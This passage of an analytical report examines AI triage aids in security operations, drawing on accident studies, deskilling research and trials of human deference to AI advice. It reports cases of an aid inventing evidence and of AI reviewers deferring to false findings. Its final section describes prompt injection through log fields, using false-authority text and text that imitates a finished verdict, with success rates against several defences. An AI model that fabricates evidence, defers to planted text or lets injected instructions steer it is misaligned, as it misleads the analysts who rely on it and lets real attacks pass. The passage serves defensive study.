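The first two views disagree about whether the aid or the overloaded team is the weak point. Engineers who study accidents tend to reject that choice, because they think neither an aid nor a person is safe or unsafe alone. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a valve in a nuclear power plant. Engineers can measure the valve's reliability, meaning how likely it is to work as specified, but the plant's safety depends on what everything else does when the valve sticks. Likewise, an aid's miss rate describes only the aid, and the harm from a miss depends on who else reads the alert and what they know.

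An accident can happen even when every part works. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its unfolding legs produced brief, expected signals in its sensors. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. Something similar could happen in triage. Suppose an aid is designed to close emails from approved suppliers on the assumption that someone has vetted them, while the purchasing department approves suppliers freely because it assumes that the aid checks their emails. An attacker who takes over a supplier's account would then get through, even though the aid and the department both followed their instructions.

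### How often both miss the same threat

Suppose an aid and an analyst both read every item without seeing each other's verdict, and either can raise the alarm. A threat gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 15% of threats, multiplying the rates gives the correct share that gets through, 2.25%, only if the threats the aid misses are no harder than average for the analyst.

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs more dependable by having several teams write the same program independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this approach and showed that independently written programs fail on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, because some inputs are harder for everybody. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that using different methods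 to write the programs makes joint failures less likely. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the idea to a radiologist and a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*.

For a threat of type x, let a(x) be the probability that the aid misses it and h(x) the probability that the analyst does. Since neither sees the other's verdict, the probability that both miss it is a(x) × h(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all the threats that arrive. If A and H are the two average miss rates, the covariance of a and h is the average of (a(x) − A) × (h(x) − H), which multiplies out to the average of a(x) × h(x) minus A × H. Rearranging gives:

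joint miss rate = A × H + covariance of a and h

The covariance is positive if threats that are hard for the aid also tend to be hard for the analyst, and negative if threats that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 threats are easy and 100 are hard, and the aid and the analyst each miss 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Each then misses 150 threats, or 15%. If their misses are independent within each group, 9 easy threats and 36 hard ones get past both. That is 4.5% of all threats, twice the 2.25% that multiplying the averages suggested. The covariance accounts for the other 2.25 percentage points.

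An attacker who sends only the hard threats, rather than a random sample of this mix, gets 36% of them through. Strigini and colleagues' model includes the frequency of each type of case. They don't consider attackers, but an attacker can set the frequency of the hardest type to 100%.

Suppose instead that the aid and the analyst have different weaknesses, so that 100 threats are hard only for the aid, another 100 are hard only for the analyst, and 800 are easy for both. Each still misses 15%, but only 2% get past both, and an attacker who picks the best type succeeds only 6% of the time. Different weaknesses therefore cut the joint miss rate for ordinary threats by a little more than half, but the attacker's success rate by five-sixths. A team that tested only ordinary threats would greatly underestimate the value of a second reader with different weaknesses.

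The same aid and analyst do much worse under auto-closing. A threat then gets through if the aid closes it, or if the aid passes it on and the analyst misses it.

| Arrangement | Ordinary threats that get through | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both read everything, same weaknesses | 4.5% | 36% |
| Both read everything, different weaknesses | 2% | 6% |
| Aid auto-closes, same weaknesses | 25.5% | 84% |
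| Aid auto-closes, different weaknesses | 28% | 64% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto-closing, because analysts with fewer alerts would probably miss less. But the aid closes 60% of the threats that are hard for it, and even a perfect analyst could not stop those. The safer arrangement gives analysts no relief, because they still have to read every alert.

The formula also stops applying once the analyst sees the aid's verdict, because it may change what the analyst does. Strigini and colleagues built a second model in which the reader's miss rate depends on whether the aid marked the cancer. In their hypothetical but realistic example, the reader misses 14% of easy cancers that the aid marks and 18% of those it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% with the mark and 90% without it. Overall, the reader misses about 14% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones.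 Since only a tenth of the cancers in ordinary screening are difficult, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers.

Making the aid ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers that average only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. A vendor could therefore improve an aid's score on common threats while hardly helping the people who use it. Strigini and colleagues warn against taking the gap between 40% and 90% as proof that readers follow the aid, because some cancers within the difficult group may be harder than others for both the reader and the aid. Distinguishing the two explanations takes more detailed data, such as the data from 50 readers and 180 mammograms that Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*.

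### How an extra safeguard can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* quotes his account of three ways this could happen, and each could apply to an AI aid for analysts.

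A *common-mode failure* happens when several safeguards fail on the same case or from the same cause. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing, 40% of failures destroy all the other engines, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine and about 0.8% with two, but about 1.2% with three. Beyond the second engine, the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare. Boeing made a similar calculation when it chose two engines for the 777. In triage, an aid's failure can make the analyst fail too if the analyst relies on the aid's summary of an email and the summary leaves out the one suspicious link.

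People may also leave the work to each other. Unlike spare engines, guards are aware of one another, and a guard who expects a colleague to respond may be slower to act. An analyst who knows that an aid has already checked an email may check it less carefully, even when well rested. The people who set up the aid may also accept more mistakes from it because they expect an analyst to catch them.

Finally, people may use the added safety to take on more risk. Sagan cites research that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. He explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger the same way. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay after an official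 reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. A security team could make the same mistake by cutting staff or connecting more monitoring software after it gets an aid. Its analysts would be as overloaded as before, and nobody would be reading the alerts the aid closed.

It is unclear how much these effects matter. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that no public data existed on their strength. In Sagan's model of people leaving work to each other, each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn had each added guard reduce the remaining effectiveness by 15% instead, the force no longer became useless. With a 5% reduction, it quickly became almost fully effective and stayed that way as more guards were added. Bunn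 also pointed out that more guards make it possible to require two people for critical tasks, which protects against a traitor among them.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that common-mode failure made extra guards counterproductive, and that leaving work to others made this worse. Taking on more risk did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode failure. This supports Sagan only modestly, because Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation mostly on Sagan's hypotheses. Common-mode failure still looks like the most serious of the three for triage, because it is also the one an attacker can cause deliberately.

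### Perrow, Leveson and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some technologies make accidents inevitable, or "normal". These technologies are complex, so failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also *tightly coupled*, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can understand and stop it. Extra safeguards make such a system more complex and may cause the accidents they were meant to prevent.

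On Perrow's account, an aid that only closes alerts is less worrying than one that also acts on them. An analyst who learns of an intrusion can reopen a closed alert, though by then the intruder may have done the damage. If the aid can also lock accounts and disconnect servers, an attacker who manipulates it could shut down part of the organisation before anyone can stop it.

Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous and that backups often fail together, but they deny that this makes accidents inevitable. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow's theory ranks as less risky, has killed many people. Leveson and colleagues think the theory fails because it treats coupling as a property of an industry, when engineers choose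 how tightly to couple each design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

Their alternative is to treat safety as a problem of control. Designers should decide which states the system must never enter, assign a person or component to prevent each one, and make sure that person or component gets accurate feedback. Auto-closing alerts fails the last requirement unless somebody reads a sample of the closed ones.

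An example from Leveson and colleagues suggests a better division of authority. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing but may not order a pilot to land. This is safe because a plane that aborts can normally try again. An aid could have similar one-way authority: it could escalate any alert but not close one. Leveson and colleagues also show that aborting is less safe at a busy airport, where the plane may come dangerously close to one taking off from another runway. An overloaded security team is more like the busy airport, since every unnecessary escalation takes time from another alert. One-way authority therefore works best where the team still has time to spare.

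### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The batteries were there to shoot down ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who investigated the shootdowns, puts the time available in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds. As in triage, the automation was meant to make up for a human limit, in this case reaction time.

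According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot fired on only two of those flights, but Hawley calculates that they made up 18% of its 11 engagements. This is the base-rate problem again, except that a false alarm here can lead to missiles being fired at a coalition aircraft instead of wasted attention. The batteries did defend against enemy missiles, since the board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one.

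The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi radar-homing missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Several other safeguards could have prevented the shootdown. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly, but the Tornado's had failed, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament. Other units might have recognised the aircraft, but FlightGlobal reported that the battery was operating alone because some of its communications equipment was still in transit. The newly trained crew had only seconds to decide and probably had little information with which to check the software's classification. The British inquiry also blamed Patriot's broad criteria for classifying missiles, the crew's training and the aircraft's route, according to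 the Aviation Safety Network.

The software was therefore not a single point of failure in the strict sense, because working identification equipment might have saved the aircraft. But the crew was hardly a separate safeguard that night. Treating the software and the crew as two independent checks, and multiplying their error rates, would have badly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

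The Army had some warning, because earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, its developers assumed that crews would make up for this, but never tested the assumption. Crews did not learn about the problem in training, which consisted largely of drills, and the prevailing culture favoured "trusting the system without question". Over 25 years of upgrades, the crew's job had changed from operating the system to supervising it, much as Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. Hawley admits that the Army's own human factors specialists also missed the significance of this change.

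The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed, but said they would also need much more expertise. Problems like those of 2003 were still common in a later test of upgraded software. A crew was already in the loop when Patriot shot down the Tornado. After a failure of its aid, an organisation might require an analyst to approve every closure. It could still end up in the same position if the analyst has ten seconds and sees only what the aid provides.

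### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, are closer to examples of a single point of failure. Together they killed 346 people. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

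Boeing had treated the pilots as the second safeguard. It assumed that they would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure, although it had not described MCAS in their manual. But the false reading that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes, which confused the pilots who were supposed to stop it. As with Patriot, the designers had relied on people to catch the machine's errors without testing whether they could under realistic conditions.

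Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. Boeing also limited how often and how strongly it can act. The comparison would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way, but the limits reduce the harm from any false reading. A security team could set similar limits, for example by forbidding its AI to close alerts about the organisation's most important servers.

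### From accidents to attacks

No opponent caused these accidents, but some of their lessons also apply to deliberate attacks. A crew may have only ten seconds to check a wrong verdict, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. Two safeguards that rely on the same sensor can both fail if it breaks or if somebody tampers with it. Accidents are therefore good evidence about what people do once a machine has made a mistake.

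Accident studies are much poorer evidence about how often the mistake will happen. The loss of the Tornado required failed identification equipment, missing communications and a flight path that resembled a missile's, all on the same night. Safety engineers can reasonably treat such a combination as rare, but an attacker can wait for favorable conditions or create them, for instance by flooding a security team with false alarms before sending the real threat. Bunn makes the same distinction between safety and security, noting that intelligent attackers "may think of an attack strategy" that designers overlooked.

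The Patriot software also mistook friendly aircraft for threats, whereas the error that matters most in triage is treating a threat as harmless, which is what an attacker wants the aid to do. A wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed, unlike a mistaken shootdown, which leads to an inquiry.

Accident reports cannot settle whether an aid does more harm than good, because investigators rarely write about cases where a crew overruled the software in time. Leveson and colleagues criticise other researchers for the opposite mistake, which is to study only organisations with good safety records and assume that their practices explain those records.

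Bunn's answer for nuclear sites was to specify the attackers a site must be able to defeat, and then collect data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. The guards know when an exercise is happening, which makes it less realistic. A security operations centre can avoid that problem by slipping test attacks into the ordinary queue.

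## Do people still catch what the aid misses?

Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent came close to such an exercise. Bono planted wrong verdicts in analysts' queues and counted how many the analysts caught. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

Bono randomly assigned the 167 participants, all professional security analysts from outside the company, to three groups. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. The 52 in the control group worked through their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group started with the emails the aid had classified as malicious and saw its verdict on every email, with a short explanation. The 59 in the "Blind" group got the same order but no verdicts and no mention of AI.

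The aid judged all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so there were no mistakes for people to catch. Only 11 of the emails were malicious, however, which makes the perfect score weak evidence of a low miss rate. An aid that misses 24% of threats would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11, by a standard formula that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to audits of AI-written drafts. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, the aid missed about 20% of threats.

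Bono therefore created mistakes by hand. To make a wrong "harmless" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, changed the aid's verdict to "harmless" and attached an explanation the aid had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. Each queue contained one of these emails, one harmless email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, and 23 emails with correct verdicts. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the aid's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct, which was true of their queues.

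### What the trial found

Bono calculated from the Aware group's results that analysts with the aid would have found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute if they had read only the emails it called malicious. Skipping the other emails accounted for 83% of the gain. The 6.5 figure assumes that the aid makes no mistakes and that 12% of emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the aid misses one threat in five, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Neither rate was observed in the trial, because the Aware group read all 25 emails.

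Analysts were more likely to miss a threat when they saw a planted verdict that wrongly called it "harmless". The Aware group, which saw these verdicts, missed 46% of these threats, while the control group, which didn't see them, missed 17%. Each analyst had only one such email, so that is roughly 26 misses among 56 people against 9 among 52. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

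Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on analysts' judgments. With the aid, 54% of analysts wrongly judged the harmless email malicious, compared with 48% without it. The Aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails. Analysts seem to have taken a "malicious" verdict as a reason to investigate and a "harmless" one as a reason to move on.

The order of the emails, as well as the verdict, may contribute to the gap between 17% and 46%. In the Aware group's queues, the wrongly cleared threat always came after the fifth email, among 19 harmless ones. An analyst who has seen nothing suspicious for a while may relax even without a verdict. A comparison with the Blind group, which saw the same order without verdicts, could separate the two effects, but Bono reports misses on the planted errors only for the other two groups.

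Pay may have mattered too. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for an honest attempt, depending on how they ranked for speed and accuracy combined. They got four points for each threat they recognised and one for each harmless email, so accepting all twenty "harmless" verdicts unread would have lost them at most 4 points out of 40 and saved most of the work. Real analysts face similar pressure, but those rewarded more generously for catching mistakes might miss fewer than 46% of them.

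### Should anyone read what the aid clears?

Bono concludes that analysts need not read emails the aid has judged harmless. They usually agree with the aid, so reading those emails takes time and adds little protection. Unaided reading also produces more false alarms. The control group flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the aid had cleared, compared with 14% in the Aware group.

The same results also support the opposite conclusion. Analysts who saw a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation still caught 54% of the threats the aid had apparently cleared. With auto-closing, they would have caught none. The control group caught 83%, which suggests that showing people the verdict first is more of a problem than having them read the cleared emails. This supports *blind re-reading*, a second check by a person who has not seen the aid's verdict. Blind re-reading of every email would bring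 the overload back, so a team would have to check only a sample.

Bono also argues that the productivity gains don't reduce protection. When the aid missed one threat in five, the combination of aid and auto-closing found 70% of threats, while the control group found 79%. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to 4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. But a trial that is too small can miss a real difference, and 4 points is more than the change of 3 points in either direction that Bono gave as an example of acceptable. The MASAI mammography trial used a stricter test, which required its researchers to rule out a given amount of harm.

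It is also unclear how well the planted mistakes represent real ones, because the aid had actually classified all of these emails as malicious. An email that it really misclassifies may be harder for people too, in which case the control group's 83% is too optimistic. Or the aid might miss an email that any analyst would catch.

### Wrong advice in mammography

Radiologists ran into the same problem more than twenty years ago. Their computer aids marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, so an unmarked scan worked rather like a "harmless" verdict. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British film readers 60 cases to read with such an aid. Half were cancers, and the researchers had picked many that the aid got wrong. It had marked the right place in only 10 of the 30 cancers,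 only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9.

The readers did so badly that the researchers suspected the cancers were too hard to see, so they showed the same scans to 19 other readers without the aid. Those readers recognised 46% of the cancers that the aid had left unmarked, compared with 21% for readers with the aid. For cancers where the aid had marked only wrong places, the figures were 66% and 53%. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on any mammogram, but with those six excluded, readers without the aid still recognised more of the unmarked cancers, 54% compared with 33%.

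Alberdi and colleagues added the second group afterwards, so they could not assign readers at random, and differences between the readers may explain part of the result. However, the group with the aid included 12 radiologists and the other group 6, which should have helped the aided group.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may search an unmarked scan less thoroughly, or may notice something ambiguous and take the missing mark as reassurance that it is nothing. Both habits are understandable, because the aid placed about two marks on the average case, most of them false alarms, so readers could learn more from a scan with no marks than from one with several. The habits cause errors only when the aid misses a cancer, but readers may not notice when it starts missing more. Four of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire thought the aid had missed the same share of cancers as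 in an earlier trial, although the share had risen from about a third to two-thirds.

That earlier trial, with 50 readers, had found no significant effect of the aid on the average reader. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that when Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that the aid raised the share of cancers caught by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. If security analysts are similar, an aid could most harm the performance of the people a team relies on for its hardest cases.

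In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

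These numbers compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so they overstate the harm of having an aid at all. The suggestions were also simulated, and they gave a category on a rating scale rather than a simple choice between cancer and no cancer. Experience gave some protection here, whereas in the older data the aid hurt the best readers most. It is unclear which pattern would hold for security analysts.

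Warning people that an aid is unreliable doesn't necessarily help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning.

### Mistakes that give no signal

The same difficulty arises with current AI agents outside medicine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

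Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's first attempt at the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the pattern is real, a security team that plants test threats to keep its analysts alert would need to plant them often.

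A team could hand the checking to a second AI, which does not get tired, but AI checkers can defer too. In Roy and colleagues' small pilot, Claude Opus 5 answered questions about medical images and then received a false finding. It abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when a software tool returned it. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none.

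### Analysts who overruled their aid

In the field study at the university security operations centre, Banstola and colleagues compared the aid's draft verdicts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The two disagreed outright on seven tickets. Each time, the aid had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

Only one of the seven was a clear mistake by the aid. The alert's documentation linked to an example of malware, and the aid reported that malware as if it had been found on the university's machine. The other six were matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the question was whether it should still be called malicious. On another ticket, the aid listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any of its searches. The analyst asked where the address had come from and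 discovered that the aid had made it up.

Banstola and colleagues think such cases ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The cases show that these analysts read the drafts and were willing to disagree. But every outright disagreement was about a possible false alarm, and the harder test is whether analysts notice a real threat that the aid calls benign. Judging by the study's counts, the analysts accepted all 38 of the aid's "benign" verdicts. Because nobody planted errors or had independent analysts repeat the work, there is no way to tell whether the aid was right all 38 times or the analysts deferred to it.

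Conditions at the university also favoured careful checking. Managers chose experienced analysts, who decided which tickets to give the aid and used it at their own risk, without official approval. Even so, they sent the aid a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Towards the end, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues say it would be interesting to see whether trust changes once management approves such a tool.

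The analysts were won over by evidence they could check at a glance. They used the aid on only three tickets in the first four weeks, but began to use it much more after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Screenshots are a sensible guard against invented evidence, but they help less with missed threats because they cannot show a search that the aid never ran.

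### Do people lose the skill to check?

In the experiments on wrong advice, people generally could have caught the mistake but did not. Bainbridge had worried earlier that people would lose the ability to do so. Practice may matter. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more threats than more experienced analysts, other things being equal. Bono suggests this is probably because junior analysts sort reported emails every day.

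The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

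The study was observational, and other changes may explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that very experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues lends this some support, because it found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping them.

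The remedy depends on whether the doctors changed a habit, which they might correct within days, or lost a skill, which takes training to rebuild. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a third possibility in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study. Doctors may practise spotting growths less because they focus more on other parts of the examination, which need not be harmful overall. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. They also noted that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

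A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss in detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The change from before AI to after it was not statistically significant for either group.

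The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when the researchers measured how they did without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. One of them, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

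A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

The Polish situation is more relevant to a security team. Its analysts would use the aid every day until they had to work without it, perhaps because an attacker had disabled it, and they would not have several months to readjust. But spotting growths on a video is a different skill from investigating an email, and none of these studies measured how well security analysts keep their skills.

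### Keeping people able to check

An organisation can end up with unpractised staff even if its managers foresee the problem. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation sensibly spends less on practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a poorer checker, it detects 86.8% in normal operation and 75% when the checker first fails.

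These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once. The model also assumes that the organisation knows the checker has stopped working. If the checker instead keeps giving an attacker wrong "harmless" verdicts, there is no outage to prompt retraining.

Retraining also takes time, so an organisation needs some skill in reserve. Suppose people lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. Gan and Gan calculate that the organisation must then start with about 37% more ability than it needs, because three rounds of losses leave 0.9³, or about 73%, of what it had. In an emergency, it could also tell its staff to flag more items. In the illustration, accepting false alarms on 20% of harmless items instead of 5% raises detection after the failure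 from 21.5% to 50.6%, but an overloaded team could hardly keep this up for long.

Some industries already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft every 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did, which is some evidence for requiring it. But counting hours is not enough. In 2016, US government auditors found that the aviation regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots who relied on automation could still fly well by hand.

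Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off, and measure performance with and without it. A security operations centre could do the same by regularly giving each analyst a batch of emails without the aid's verdicts. Including some emails the aid had closed would also help show what it was missing. The batch would need some planted threats as well, because real ones are so rare among closed emails that analysts would otherwise get little practice at finding them.

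## Can attackers steer the aid through what it reads?

In Bono's trial, the experimenter supplied the wrong "harmless" verdicts. An attacker would have to make the aid produce them, most directly by inserting text into the material it reads. Researchers have tried this on AI systems that read security and system logs, and it often worked on the models they tested.

### Why the exposure is structural

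A log is a record that software keeps of events such as website visits and failed logins. If someone tries to log in under an invented user name, the server may record that name. It may also record the web address each visitor requested and the label the visitor's browser uses to identify itself, and visitors can set both to whatever they like. The sender of an email chooses almost all of its text.

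*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers have an unusually easy way to get text to an AI that reads security logs. To get an AI assistant to read a doctored web page, an attacker must first place the text where a user will later retrieve it. But a security log is designed to record text from attackers, and a single request to a website can carry both an attack and the text that would hide it.

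Conventional software generally keeps instructions and data apart. A language model receives both as text, first the operator's request to judge an alert and then the alert itself. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into the alert in the hope that the model will follow them. Developers can label the alert as untrusted and train the model to ignore orders inside it, but this only makes the model less likely to mistake those orders for the operator's. A human analyst who found a message from a supposed manager in a log entry would be much harder to fool, because managers don't send messages that way.

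Outsiders' text does not always reach the model, since the logging software may cut it short or the aid may fetch only some entries. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* traces which fields survive as they pass through a real company's systems. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, the log summariser first searched for relevant entries and passed only those to the model. When the testers hid one manipulated entry among 100, the attack never succeeded because the search never picked that entry, so the result is no evidence that the model would have resisted.

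### Tests on AI that reads security logs

Pandey and Bhujang generated log entries that recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to read protected files, then added manipulative text to one field that an outsider could have written. They had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of manipulative text against four levels of defence on each of the three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions with 120 malicious entries each.

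Half of the manipulations hardly worked. The model never classified an attack as harmless when the text was a blunt order to disregard its instructions or an imitation of encoded data. This shows that the model could recognise the attacks, so its mistakes in the other cases probably came from the manipulation and not from difficult evidence.

Text that claimed false authority succeeded much more often. Without defences, the model classified 68% of those attacks as harmless. Text that imitated the structure of the log or of a finished verdict succeeded in only 17% of classifications, but it caused 96% of summaries to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that it was harmless. None of those summaries had an explicit "harmless" label, so software that checked only for the label would have missed the problem.

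Summaries were the weakest task overall. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to the greater number of choices involved in a summary, including which evidence to mention and how to express doubt. This is a problem for arrangements in which the aid only advises, because an analyst who reads a reassuring summary may see no reason to open the log.

The defences lowered the attacks' average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text, from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the best one. But these averages include the two kinds of text that hardly worked, which a competent attacker would not use. The right-hand column below averages the three tasks using only the most successful kind of text for each.

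| Defence | All kinds of text | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Labels that mark outsiders' text as untrusted | 17.3% | 43% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 26% |
| Labels and a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% | 30% |

On this measure, even the better defences let through more than a quarter of attacks. The last two swap places in the ranking, although the difference is too small to mean much. Adding defences did not always help. Attacks using false authority fooled the classifier 15% of the time when it had only the labels, but 33% of the time when the researchers also restricted its answers.

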